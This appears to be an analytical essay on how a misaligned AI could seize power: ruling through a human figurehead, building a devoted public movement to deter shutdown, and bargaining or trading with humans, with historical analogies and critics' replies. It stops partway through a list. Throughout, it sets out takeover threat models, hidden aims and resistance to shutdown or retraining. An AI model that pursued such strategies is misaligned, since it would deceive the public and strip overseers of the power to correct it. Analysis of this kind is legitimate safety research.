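Early in 2028 the committee and Agent-5 persuade the government to merge the country's AI projects, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies suspect the CEO and demand that their own AIs examine Agent-5. Those AIs find nothing wrong because Agent-5 is too far ahead of them. The rivals still aren't convinced, but some of them have disliked the CEO for years, so officials dismiss their suspicions as envy.

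Agent-5 next makes the CEO popular. It writes his speeches, tells him what to post online, and tilts social media towards favourable stories about him. It also helps other ambitious people with their speeches and posts, but gives him and his allies better help. One of his political allies wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him, until he holds the real power and the president has only formal authority, like a Japanese shogun and emperor. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with the CEO first. The two countries' presidents then hold a ceremony to approve what he has agreed.

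By this time the CEO could probably seize office by force, but AI Futures Project expects that even a coup with superintelligent help would cause needless turmoil and resistance. Instead, the public gradually gets used to him. The president mishandles a crisis, and the CEO resolves it. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. People joke about his dominance at first and eventually take it for granted. The nominal rulers are useful to him partly because they fail, taking the blame while he gets the credit.

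Members of the AI Futures Project team put the probability of a CEO using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming humanity avoids AI takeover. Their estimate would be higher if it included small groups. But because it excludes AI takeover, it doesn't measure how likely a misaligned AI is to take over through a CEO. The story also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its CEO is power-hungry, and the team leaves readers to decide how dubious the second assumption is.

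### If the AI were using the CEO

AI Futures Project adds that the story would look "basically identical from the outside" if the AI were exploiting the CEO and later turned on him. The CEO would give the same speeches, and his ally would still win the presidency. The president would be a figurehead for the CEO, who would be a figurehead for the AI while believing that it served him.

The CEO's plan works only if AIs reliably end up with the goals their developers intend and other people find it hard to tell what those goals are. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these two assumptions are in tension. If other people can't easily tell what an AI's goals are, neither can the CEO, so he may need to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead.

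The resemblance might protect a misaligned AI for a while. If journalists proved that the CEO controlled the president, the scandal would be about an ambitious man, and the obvious response would be to remove him. But he would make a worse scapegoat than a politician, because an inquiry into his power would soon lead to his AI. A president who merely took bad advice would draw much less attention to the source of that advice.

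Filan asks whether this danger would deter a CEO. A company that can give an AI a secret loyalty has shown that an AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI is also hiding other goals from the company. Filan imagines a CEO who is 95% sure he can trust his AI. The CEO already has a comfortable life, so a 5% chance of hastening disaster seems a bad bet.

Davidson isn't convinced. The company might have better tests than outsiders, and he expects people to be able to create secret loyalties well before AIs can successfully hide aims of their own. A company that has decided to release an AI has also accepted some risk that it is misaligned. But he concedes to Filan that a CEO planning a coup would probably want to spread his AI faster than he otherwise would, so worries about misalignment might hold him back.

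Davidson is probably right that the CEO's plan could work as intended for a time. But in the scenario, the CEO relies on Agent-4 to make its much more capable successor loyal too, and he has no independent way to check that it has done so.

### Helpers who know and helpers who do not

A figurehead who knows that he serves an AI can betray it, and he would have much better evidence than an outsider's suspicions. The AI would have some hold over him, because exposure would probably ruin him as well. It could also offer him wealth and fame, but he would have reason to doubt its promises. Forethought points out that AI would let a coup leader replace even his closest allies once he no longer needed them. Likewise, a figurehead is valuable to the AI only while it needs a human in office. If he understands this, he has a reason to turn on it early, when others could still act on what he told them.

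A figurehead who thinks the AI serves him has no secret to reveal. But he also thinks he is in charge, and may act like it. The CEO in the scenario grows megalomaniacal and decides that his destiny is to lead humanity into interstellar conquest. A misaligned AI could advise such a man but not give him orders, and its advice would have to look good for him. If he wanted a second opinion from a rival's AI, the misaligned AI would have to talk him out of it without seeming to have an interest in the matter.

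Somebody who does not know that an AI is involved is safer still, but could hardly run a government for it. Sable's clients think they have hired a human freelancer, and each can do Sable a small service. A president, however, makes decisions all day and would at some point ask where the advice was coming from.

A misaligned AI would therefore probably prefer a figurehead who knows that he relies on an AI but misunderstands its aims. But it would have to put up with his independence, and it might not learn how independent he was until they disagreed about something important.

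### Leaders whom foreign powers installed

No AI has yet ruled through a figurehead, so the best available evidence concerns governments that put leaders in power abroad. The political scientist Alexander Downes counted about 120 forced removals of foreign leaders between 1816 and 2011 for his book *Catastrophic Success* (2023), according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*. The United States carried out nearly a third of them.

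Governments that install a leader in another country tend to assume that he will follow their wishes. Downes wrote in Good Authority's *Does Putin really want regime change in Ukraine?* (2022) that they forget he also answers to his own public, which usually wants something different. Either the foreign government or the public can remove him violently, and pleasing one angers the other. Downes calls this the problem of competing principals.

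His numbers suggest that it is a serious one. In a short post about his book, *Alexander B. Downes's "Catastrophic Success"* (2022), he describes the results of an analysis covering all countries from 1816 to 2008:

| What the foreign power did | Risk of civil war over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Any imposed regime change, on average | More than doubled |
| Installed a new leader, usually an autocrat | More than tripled |
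| Installed a new leader and built political institutions | Rose by a smaller amount |
| Restored the country's most recent leader | No effect |

Imposed leaders were also more likely than others to lose power violently, and their patrons did not get reliable friends. In *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, Downes and O'Rourke (2018) found that in the ten years after one country overthrew another's government, the two were as likely to fight as pairs of countries with no regime change, and more likely if the intervener had installed a dictator. Downes and O'Rourke think imposed dictators are the most vulnerable imposed leaders because they often have little support at home and depend most on their patrons.

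This creates a tradeoff for an AI choosing a figurehead. Someone with no following of his own would owe his position to the AI and might seem the most obedient choice, but he would also be the easiest to overthrow. A leader with real support would last longer but could more easily ignore the AI. The results for restored leaders fit this pattern, although such leaders usually returned after a coup or another foreign intervention and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

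The threefold increase probably overstates the danger to an AI. Downes's second explanation for the civil wars is that an invasion can scatter the defeated army. Iraq's army scattered in 2003, leaving armed men across the country who could join an insurgency. An AI that quietly advised a lawful president would not destroy his army, so only the first explanation, the conflict between patron and public, would apply.

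An AI might also need its figurehead for less time than a foreign government does. Downes and O'Rourke use Iran as a warning, because the shah whom the United States backed in the 1953 coup became so unpopular that hostility towards him spread to his patron. But he stayed in power for 26 years, until the 1979 revolution, which is far longer than the OpenBrain CEO would need to last. Mexico's emperor, whom Napoleon III's troops put in power in the 1860s, lasted only three years before his opponents overthrew and executed him. Even that might be long enough in the faster AI scenarios.

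Even if a figurehead did not know that he served an AI, and so felt no conflict of loyalty, his policies would have to satisfy both the AI and the public. If the AI's advice harmed the public too much, he would become unpopular, and he might lose his office or his trust in the AI. The AI would therefore have to limit how much it harmed the public for its own benefit.

### The East India Company in Bengal

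The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, held power in Bengal for fifteen years behind a nominal sovereign. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler, or nawab, at the battle of Plassey. One of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops, and the Company made him nawab as a reward.

Mir Jafar soon faced the problem Downes describes. He had promised the Company and its officers enormous sums, and he could not pay them without neglecting his own soldiers and taking more money from his subjects. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three districts and seemed more capable.

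Mir Qasim was more capable than the Company wanted. He moved his court further from its base in Calcutta and built a modern army. He also objected to Company employees who traded on their own account without paying duties. When they would not stop, he abolished the duties for everybody so that local merchants could compete. War broke out in 1763, and the Company brought back Mir Jafar. The next year it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, who included the Mughal emperor, at the battle of Buxar.

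The Company chose a second figurehead to fix the failings of the first, but within three years he was fighting the Company, which recovered because it had the better army.

In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company now had a legal title of its own, but it left most of the work to an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, while the nawab kept formal responsibility for public order and criminal justice. In 1767 Clive wrote to his colleagues that the nawab had only the name and shadow of authority, but that they had to appear to respect it. He warned that ruling openly could offend other European powers and cause trouble for the Company in London.

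Ruling through local officials turned out to be expensive. The Company's officers did not know how much tax the land could bear or how much the local collectors kept for themselves. A famine struck in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, later estimated that it killed a third of the population, though historians dispute that figure. The Company was also running short of money, and its directors in London blamed Reza Khan for disappointing revenues. In 1771 they ordered the Company to "stand forth as diwan", meaning to manage the taxes through its own employees. Hastings carried out the order the next year, moved the treasury to Calcutta and arrested Reza Khan, whom an inquiry later cleared.

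A human front is supposed to take the blame, and Reza Khan did. But the Company's directors believed the accusations against him, so they removed him and had their own employees do his job, which left the Company without a buffer. By then it had beaten the strongest powers nearby, so it also had less to fear from ruling openly. It still gave up the old forms gradually, leaving criminal justice formally with the nawab until 1790 and issuing coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835.

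Bengal is better evidence about the loyalty of figureheads than about secrecy. Everyone who mattered there knew how powerful the East India Company was, and the fiction that the nawab ruled mainly served to preserve familiar forms of authority and avoid provoking outsiders. An AI whose figurehead did not know he was one would be attempting a deception that is much harder to maintain.

### Advice without an army

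In some ways an AI could control a figurehead far better than the Company controlled the nawabs. Letters between Calcutta and London took months, and the Company's officers saw only part of what happened at court. An AI could talk to a president all day, recommend his staff and eventually do their jobs. It might also keep the accounts, and so know much more about the money. The Company took over from its deputy largely because it did not trust his figures, and an AI might never have that reason to take formal authority. AI Futures Project imagines that Congress and the president might keep their titles far into the future, like "the King of England".

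But the Company could remove a nawab, and did so twice in six years. The foreign patrons in Downes's data could often send troops as well. An AI at an early stage has no army, so it could not remove a figurehead by force. If he stopped listening, it could try to persuade him, threaten to expose him, or look for somebody to replace him, perhaps at the next election. But he might be able to have it switched off.

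The AI's position would change once it controlled weapons. In the CEO scenario, Agent-5 gets secret control over some of the army's autonomous weapons late in 2028, more than a year after the company's AIs became loyal to the CEO. If those AIs had been misaligned, until then they would have depended on the CEO not realising it.

It might also take much longer than that. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling different kinds of equipment, with contractors and military security staff checking the designs. He thinks it might be very hard for one AI to make sure that all of them would obey. Forethought recommends that governments make this harder still by buying military AI from several independent suppliers and not letting any one person command enough of it to stage a coup. If governments did both, even a willing figurehead could not give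 his AI control of an army.

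## The case for winning open public support first

An AI that rules through a figurehead could lose its position if that person changed his mind, while an AI with millions of supporters would depend less on any one of them. Public support might also give it people who willingly do what it asks, some legal protection, and voters ready to punish any politician who tried to shut it down.

To shut down an AI, people have to find out what it is doing and then decide to act. Secrecy makes discovery less likely, while a large public following makes a shutdown less likely even after discovery. The following matters more the longer the AI needs protection, because even a carefully kept secret will probably come out eventually.

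### Obedience without force

In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler concludes that people obey mainly because they think the authorities are legitimate, rather than because they fear punishment. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and interviewed about half of them again a year later, asking how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who felt they ought to obey the authorities reported breaking fewer laws, and the risk of getting caught made much less difference.

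In a later lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler argues that deterrence is costly and does little to make people comply. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats can weaken people's commitment to rules and to the authorities behind them. An AI confined to a data centre has no police, so it would need people to obey willingly even more than a government does.

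In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler write that when people accept a government's right to govern, they volunteer for the army and help solve local problems. They also pay their taxes, and Levi and her colleagues call this compliance "quasi-voluntary" because the state still punishes those who refuse. If people accepted an AI's authority in the same way, engineers might keep its servers running, towns might approve its power lines, and soldiers might hesitate if ordered to cut off its electricity.

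Tyler's work also suggests how an AI could earn this acceptance. According to his theory of procedural justice, people judge an authority largely by how it treats them, including whether it listens, applies the rules evenly and shows respect. A chatbot can be patient and polite to everyone at once, whatever its aims. People would probably take this fair treatment as a sign of good intentions, even though it would be poor evidence of them.

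But Tyler studied police and courts that people had known all their lives, so his findings are good evidence that legitimacy would be useful to an AI, though they hardly show that an AI could gain it. In the Chicago study, people's own sense of right and wrong also influenced their behaviour more than legitimacy did, so followers who would give an AI money or votes might still refuse to hurt their neighbours for it.

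### Supporters as a shield

An AI has no right to free speech or association, but its supporters in a democracy do. They can publish its speeches, found a party or a church around it, and sue a government that interferes. The company that owns the AI can also sue. A government trying to shut the AI down might still win, but it would need a legal basis, and the AI might keep running while judges considered the case.

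The political obstacles could be larger. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that the most visible harms of restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Many people may also want development to continue because AI helps cure diseases, does dangerous jobs or keeps them company. AI companies might win support by promising future benefits. According to the paper, the immediate harms of restraint would probably be smaller than the risks of continuing development, but voters would notice those harms first.

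*The Closing Window* also gives two reasons to doubt how well public support would protect an AI. Job losses or misuse of AI might turn the public against it. And a government could ideally let people keep using existing systems while it stopped the development of new ones. People who would protest to keep an assistant they talk to every day might not protest for its right to design a successor. Popular support may therefore protect an AI's existence much better than it protects the growth a misaligned AI would need to gain control.

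Even so, this is more protection than a hidden AI would have after exposure. If journalists discovered that an unknown AI had been steering several ministers, few people would have any reason to defend it, and the ministers might condemn it to save themselves. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to slow down, nobody comes to Agent-4's rescue.

If an AI wins public support openly, its opponents can't discredit it by revealing that it is an AI, because the public already knows. They would have to prove something damaging about its aims, which its supporters would not want to believe. Convincing proof could still turn those supporters against it quickly, as Beetham's point about standards suggests.

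### The memetic cocoon

A user of the forum LessWrong who writes as KAP has set out this strategy in the most detail. KAP's *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025), which was online by 18 November 2025, describes an AI that surrounds itself with human supporters before it reaches for physical power. (A meme, in this sense, is an idea that spreads from person to person.) KAP calls the scenario very uncertain and has revised it more than once. It depends on several conditions:

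- The AI understands history and human psychology extremely well, but does not respect people's right to choose how their society develops.
- It needs so much computing power that it can run in only a few large data centres, where people can find it and switch it off.
- It cannot seize physical infrastructure, or cannot try without an unacceptable risk to its own survival.
- It may talk to the public on a large scale, for example through apps and social media.
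- It cannot quickly improve itself until seizing infrastructure becomes safe.

KAP tells a story about such an AI, called Toddler Shoggoth. (Shoggoths are monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and AI researchers use the name as a running joke about how alien language models are.) Toddler Shoggoth first considers building physical power in secret. But any robot workforce or weapons project would become too big to hide while it was still too small to win a fight. As KAP puts it, "no one is going to allow Toddler Shoggoth to build a drone factory".

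Toddler Shoggoth then considers winning over the small group of people who run it. Unless it won over all the important people at almost the same time, someone it had not yet reached could raise the alarm, and the company might split. Even if it succeeded, legislators, the public or a foreign government could still force a shutdown. It therefore decides to make as many people as possible not want it shut down, including those who have no direct control over it.

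This is a good argument against relying on insiders who know what they are joining, but it works less well against Agent-5's approach in *AI 2027*. The officials there don't know they are helping an AI take over, so Agent-5 doesn't need to recruit them all at once, and none of them knows of a conspiracy to betray. KAP's point about outsiders still applies to Agent-5 until it has made the whole country depend on it.

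Toddler Shoggoth's following starts with odd, funny posts that the company tolerates because they keep users engaged. Some users become devoted to the AI, a movement forms, and the company finds it can sell a way of life as well as a product. The followers start producing things that other people need. As they prosper, they attract people who care little for the movement's ideas but want a share of the money. The AI waits until then to openly ask human workers to build the machines that will eventually make it independent of them.

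At first, politicians considering a shutdown only have to decide whether a company should withdraw a misbehaving product. Once the movement has grown, they have to decide whether to take away something that millions of citizens say has improved their lives. KAP compares this change to the history of electricity and the internet, which began as curiosities and which many people now consider a right. The movement doesn't need to be a majority, because politicians often give way to a minority that votes on a single issue when everyone else cares about it only a little.

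KAP guesses, without giving a source, that 25–30% of the public take up fanatical new beliefs fairly easily, and treats this group as the movement's starting point. Even if the figure is right, these people would not necessarily be open to every fanatical belief, and some might instead join a movement to destroy data centres.

The scenario does not require everyone to be a fanatic, though. An earlier version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that people dismiss the idea of an AI cult because they imagine mass mind control, but that past successful movements have included opportunists as well as true believers. This seems right, and it makes the scenario more plausible than the word "cult" suggests.

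The earlier version also scores present conditions from 0 to 10, where 0 rules the scenario out and 10 is most favourable to the AI. KAP gives AI's ability to influence people a 3. The protection a particular AI would get from any movement around it scores a 2, though KAP thinks this is rising. These scores are one person's impressions from late 2025. KAP calls them highly subjective, and the later revision leaves them out.

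KAP gives a much higher score, 8 out of 10, to how unthinkable it would be to shut down or severely restrict AI in general, because so many interests would oppose it. Together with the score of 2, this suggests that the public and the economy already protect AI as a whole but do very little to protect any one system. A company can retire a model and offer its users another. Some users will object, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but most will still have an AI to use.

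### What the followers would not know

Toddler Shoggoth gives different people different reasons to support it. Some revere it. Others see a useful partnership that makes everyone richer, and like the religious language as a metaphor. The most cynical think it will win anyway and want to be on its side. KAP's follow-up, *Stratified Memes* (2025), explains how such a mixed group can stay united. People who see a meaning in a message that others miss often have social reasons not to point it out. When executives announce that the company will be "tightening the belt", some employees hear prudence and others hear layoffs, and anyone who openly mentions layoffs gets a reputation as a troublemaker.

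The cynical followers know that the AI is seeking power, but even they do not know why. KAP describes the prosperous society around the AI as a temporary stage on the way to goals unrelated to human welfare. Under this strategy, the AI is open about its identity and increasingly about its power, but it hides its aims, so exposure is still a risk to it.

The mixture also has weaknesses that KAP says little about. The followers who understand the AI's ambitions best are the opportunists, and they would leave as soon as it seemed likely to lose. A public movement produces a lot of text, so a reporter could compare what the AI tells its worshippers with what it tells its investors.

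Many of the less devoted followers could be people who resent political elites. Voters who think that all politicians lie and look after their friends may prefer an outsider, even if they know little else about him. In 2015, after a corruption scandal brought down Guatemala's president, the country elected Jimmy Morales, a television comedian whose slogan was "neither corrupt nor a thief". An AI could claim to be even less like a politician, since it has no party career and no relatives to favor. Attacks by ministers and newspapers might then help the AI, because its supporters would expect the establishment to attack any threat to its power. The AI's most awkward problem would be its owner, probably one of the richest companies in the world. Guatemalans also could tell little about what Morales would do from the fact that he was not a politician. He later ended the mandate of the UN-backed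 anti-corruption commission that was investigating him.

### Would campaigning be any safer than seizing power?

If a cautious AI rejects seizing power because people might notice, it should worry about a public campaign for the same reason. KAP replies that people watch for open threats and pay less attention to attempts to change their minds. There must also be things the AI could say that would shift opinion slightly at very little risk. It could build support in small steps, and each gain in followers would make the next step a little safer.

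This reply mostly holds for the early steps. A failed attempt to seize a weapons factory gives people a strong reason to shut the AI down, while a post that persuades no one does the AI almost no harm. But the risks of many small steps add up. The company stores what its AI writes, and a thousand messages might reveal a pattern even if no single one looks alarming. Developers could also correct the behaviour by retraining the model, without a dramatic shutdown for its followers to resist.

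A successful movement would also draw attention to its leader. KAP argues that the people best placed to shut the AI down may not want to, because it earns them so much money, and that they may even come to share its outlook. If other institutions realize what is happening, KAP says the AI could tie its own existence to their interests.

The company might well behave like this, at least for a while. But many others would lose from the AI's success, including rival companies, established churches, and political parties that the AI's followers abandon. They would have strong reason to pay researchers to examine it. A foreign government might be the hardest to deter, because few of the AI's supporters would vote in its elections. Attention is therefore a serious drawback of the open path, and KAP's answer deals only with institutions that the AI is able to please.

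One commenter on the post suggests how a government could divide the movement. Some of the AI's most likely early supporters are people who think AIs may be persons. During a pause in AI development, a government could promise to archive existing models but not to keep running them. Being archived would be nearly as bad for the AI as being shut down, but the promise might satisfy supporters who only want to prevent its destruction, and leave the committed followers more isolated.

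### Slow progress and few rivals

Most movements take years to grow, so Toddler Shoggoth needs a long period in which it can sway a population but cannot safely overpower one. KAP accepts this and argues that at least some such period must exist. Some human leaders have won over whole nations, but even the cleverest human cannot hack all the world's infrastructure, so the ability to sway a population seems to come before the ability to overpower one.

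That is a reasonable argument for a gap between the two abilities, but it doesn't establish whether the gap would last weeks or years. In *AI 2027* it would be short, and an AI that expected to become unstoppable soon would have little reason to found a movement. KAP aims only to show that we cannot assume a short gap.

Another comment on the post points out that regulation could keep AI at an intermediate level for a long time, if governments strictly limited the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Lifting the limit would then be an obvious cause for a persuasive AI to campaign for. But many organisations could afford training runs that small, so the AI would probably have more rivals.

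Rival AIs are a separate problem for this scenario. The earlier version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* credits Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, with the objection that if many developers can build an AI capable of takeover, and faster methods than mass persuasion exist, at least one of those AIs will probably try a faster method. An AI that was still gathering followers could lose to it. KAP replies that if each improvement requires vastly more computing power, only the richest developer will be able to afford the most capable AI, and that AI may have no equal for years.

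This could happen, but KAP admits that it isn't the case now, and scores the world 2 out of 10 for having a single dominant AI. When several companies are only months apart, a movement that takes five years to build is a poor plan on its own. A quicker kind of popularity might still help. For example, in the AI Futures Project's scenario with rival companies, Agent-4's appeal to foreign governments does not depend on a cult.

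### How long popular support would be worth having

A misaligned AI would value its supporters only while it needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If AI did these jobs, states would have less reason to care what their people wanted, and so would an AI that had won power with public support.

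*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model of a relationship that benefits both humans and an AI. The model assumes that a more capable AI is also more independent, has more bargaining power and loses less in a conflict with humans. People have leverage over the AI while they control something it cannot get elsewhere. Once it no longer depends on them, their only remaining leverage is the ability to punish it for being misaligned. The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions, which may not hold, since an AI might become very capable and still need people to repair its power stations for decades.

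Open support is therefore useful mainly while an AI is in Bales's Goldilocks zone. That period could be long if robots improve slowly, and supporters have the most bargaining power during it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends using such a period to build devices that commit the AI to future terms, while people can still halt the move to more capable and independent systems. Supporters who trusted the AI completely might see no need to ask for these commitments.

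## Critics who expect bargaining, or no deliberate choice at all

An AI that hides, rules through a figurehead or builds a popular movement is trying to get control that people cannot take back. Some critics think a misaligned AI would have little reason to try, because it could get most of what it wanted by working and trading for it. Others doubt that there would be a single AI with a plan, or that humans could lose power only if there were one.

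### Barnett's case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, points out that an AI may do what people want because it shares their values or because they pay it. A company could hire an AI that cared only about making paperclips. The AI would do its job and spend its wages on paperclips, and both sides would be better off. Employers already have this kind of relationship with their staff, few of whom care about the company's goals for their own sake.

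A takeover attempt looks unattractive by comparison. It might fail, and the AI could then lose everything. Somebody might discover the plan early, and each extra ally the AI recruits makes that more likely. Fighting also destroys things that both sides could have used. An exceptionally capable AI could earn exceptionally high wages instead, and buy what it wanted. Barnett adds that human weakness works both ways. The easier people are to defeat, the less of a threat they are, so an AI gains less by defeating them. (One reply is that even weak people remain a threat as long as they can build another AI with different goals.)

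Barnett expects AIs to respect human property for much the same reasons that young workers respect pensioners' savings. AIs would inherit our laws and customs, and large-scale theft would upset the stable rules they rely on to make plans. AIs also become obsolete, so an AI that helped to rob humanity would set a precedent that more capable AIs could later use against it. This last argument applies only to an AI that expects its successors to have different goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids the problem by designing its own successor.

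Barnett accepts that takeover is possible. In an outline of his argument, he guessed a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

At present, an AI's owner keeps whatever the AI earns, can forbid it to make deals, and can delete it at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say they think this legal position makes violent conflict more likely. They note that a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to resist. The government would probably take the company's side, so the AI would have a reason to disempower people in general.

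Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. Either side could instead ignore the other and get on with its own projects.

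| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The model has no move for hiding, but an AI that planned to attack would want people to think it was ignoring them.

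Some simple remedies fail in this model. Threatening to punish the AI achieves little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would be hard to believe, since people might break it as AIs became more capable. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce agreements of this size. In the model, each completed trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game, so trading is worth more than attacking over a long enough period.

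With these numbers, an AI would need about 1,667 trades to match the 5,000 it gets by attacking people who have left it alone, which is very few in an economy with billions of transactions. But if each trade had more than about a 0.06% chance of being the last, attacking would have the higher average payoff. The payoffs are made up, so these figures are not predictions about real AIs, but they show how much the argument depends on the AI expecting a long future. An AI may not expect one if it thinks its developers will replace it within a year.

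Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that is convinced the other is about to attack still does best by attacking. Contract rights make peace more valuable, but peace depends on each side expecting the other to keep it.

The proposal would make openness more attractive. An AI can't sign a contract in its own name without revealing that it exists, and if it can lawfully earn computing time for its own projects, it has less reason to hide them. It would also have less need for a figurehead, because it could own a building or sue a customer itself, though it would still need one to hold political office.

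If Salib and Goldstein are right, giving AIs enforceable rights should make them resist shutdown less and admit more about what they want. The takeover scenarios give no reason to expect this, because wages would not satisfy an AI that wants total control. Good behaviour alone would be hard to interpret, though, since Agent-5 would also honour its contracts while it was weak. It would be better evidence if an AI, in return for payment, admitted to a seriously unwelcome goal rather than a minor one.

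### When the two sides cannot agree

Goldstein is more pessimistic in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which he wrote alone. He uses political scientists' bargaining model of war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. They may still go to war if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs.

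People could misjudge their chances in a war against an AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Many may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so consider victory certain. An AI that hid its abilities, as Sable does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make these mistakes more likely and give people little reason to offer it good terms. An AI that wants to bargain therefore has to reveal some of the power that an AI preparing to take over would keep secret, and people might respond by shutting it down instead of negotiating.

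Trust is difficult because the balance of power would keep changing. If people expect an AI to be much stronger next year, they can't rely on an agreement it makes this year, and they may prefer to attack while they can still win. The AI, knowing this, may attack first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. Some of the things humans and AIs would most want to negotiate over are also forms of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do people who let an AI improve itself.

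A war between people and an AI might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, and each side may spare the other's civilians so that its own are spared. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

A commenter on Barnett's outline argued that if people are getting better at aligning AI, a misaligned AI that gains a large advantage over them may expect to lose that advantage soon and decide to use it quickly. The commenter added that it would be hard to negotiate a peaceful transfer of so much power in a few years. Barnett agreed that this was a problem, but thought the other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover were significantly weaker.

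### Votes for AIs

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including more trade and limits on how fast AI improves. His most unusual suggestion is to let AIs take part in democracy. Existing countries could make them citizens, or people could help create a democratic AI state, perhaps with its own territory in a place like Antarctica. He bases this suggestion on the "democratic peace", the finding of many political scientists that democracies almost never go to war with each other. He also thinks AIs that identified with a particular country would be less likely to join other AIs against humanity.

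The evidence for the democratic peace comes from human voters, who cannot copy themselves. If every copy of an AI had a vote, its owner could win an election by buying more computers. If all its copies shared one vote, a large part of the workforce would have almost no say. Giving AIs property but no vote could also be unstable, because they could probably foresee that governments might take the property away. The commenter who worried about a temporary advantage also imagined AIs owning more than 95% of capital within a few years, and thought human governments might well tax it away.

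Goldstein's suggestion of AI citizenship would give AIs less reason to overthrow a government, but it would also make the open path legal. A misaligned AI could campaign as an AI and win office without disclosing its final aims. This would not be a takeover as long as voters could remove it at the next election, but once in office it could attempt an executive coup, as some elected human leaders have.

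### When the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein's argument, like Bales's Goldilocks zone, covers only AIs that still have something to gain or fear from people. Goldstein sets the same limit in his paper on war, where he compares conflict with a far stronger AI to humans stepping on anthills.

Still, Salib and Goldstein think trade could remain worthwhile for longer than many people expect, because of *comparative advantage*. An AI might answer a town council's letters better than any clerk, but it might gain more by using that computing time to design drugs and paying the clerk to answer the letters. People could therefore have work even if AIs were better at everything.

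This is a reason for an AI to hire people, but it doesn't guarantee wages they could live on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. An AI strong enough to take the land might also value it more than any work its inhabitants could do. An AI has no selfish reason to give people more resources than it would use up defeating them, so people can expect worse terms as defeating them takes fewer resources.

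An AI that wanted the resources of space might not care much about the damage from a war on Earth, though it would worry a great deal about losing one. Another commenter on Barnett's outline suggested that such an AI might not mind spending fifty years rebuilding. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is patient because it has the same kind of goal.

Trade could also benefit everyone and still leave humans powerless. Barnett accepts that people may end up weak compared with AIs, but thinks they could live comfortably on their investments and government benefits. But rich people can lose power in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

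If AIs came to own nearly everything through honest deals, and people could no longer buy it back or vote to change the rules, humanity would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even if people lived comfortably without working. Barnett and his critics disagree about both how likely this is and how bad it would be.

### Is anyone able to carry out the plan?

Barnett also doubts that any single AI, or united group of AIs, could take over. Wealth among individuals, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unevenly distributed, but a single individual, country or company rarely has more than 80% of the total. He expects AIs from different companies to compete, and thinks their ability to act together will grow gradually enough for people to notice. A commenter suggested comparing species instead, where humans have almost all the power. It is hard to choose between these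 comparisons without knowing how different advanced AI will be from a company or a country.

James Fodor has a more practical objection. Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, examines the premises of Bostrom's book one by one. He has also criticised the takeover stories of Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks hurry past the difficult parts:

- *Research.* The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress has not obviously sped up. Fodor thinks that better data, instruments and institutions often matter more than additional intelligence.
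- *Weapons.* The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production. A new kind of weapon also needs factories, materials and a great deal of testing, all of which are hard to hide.
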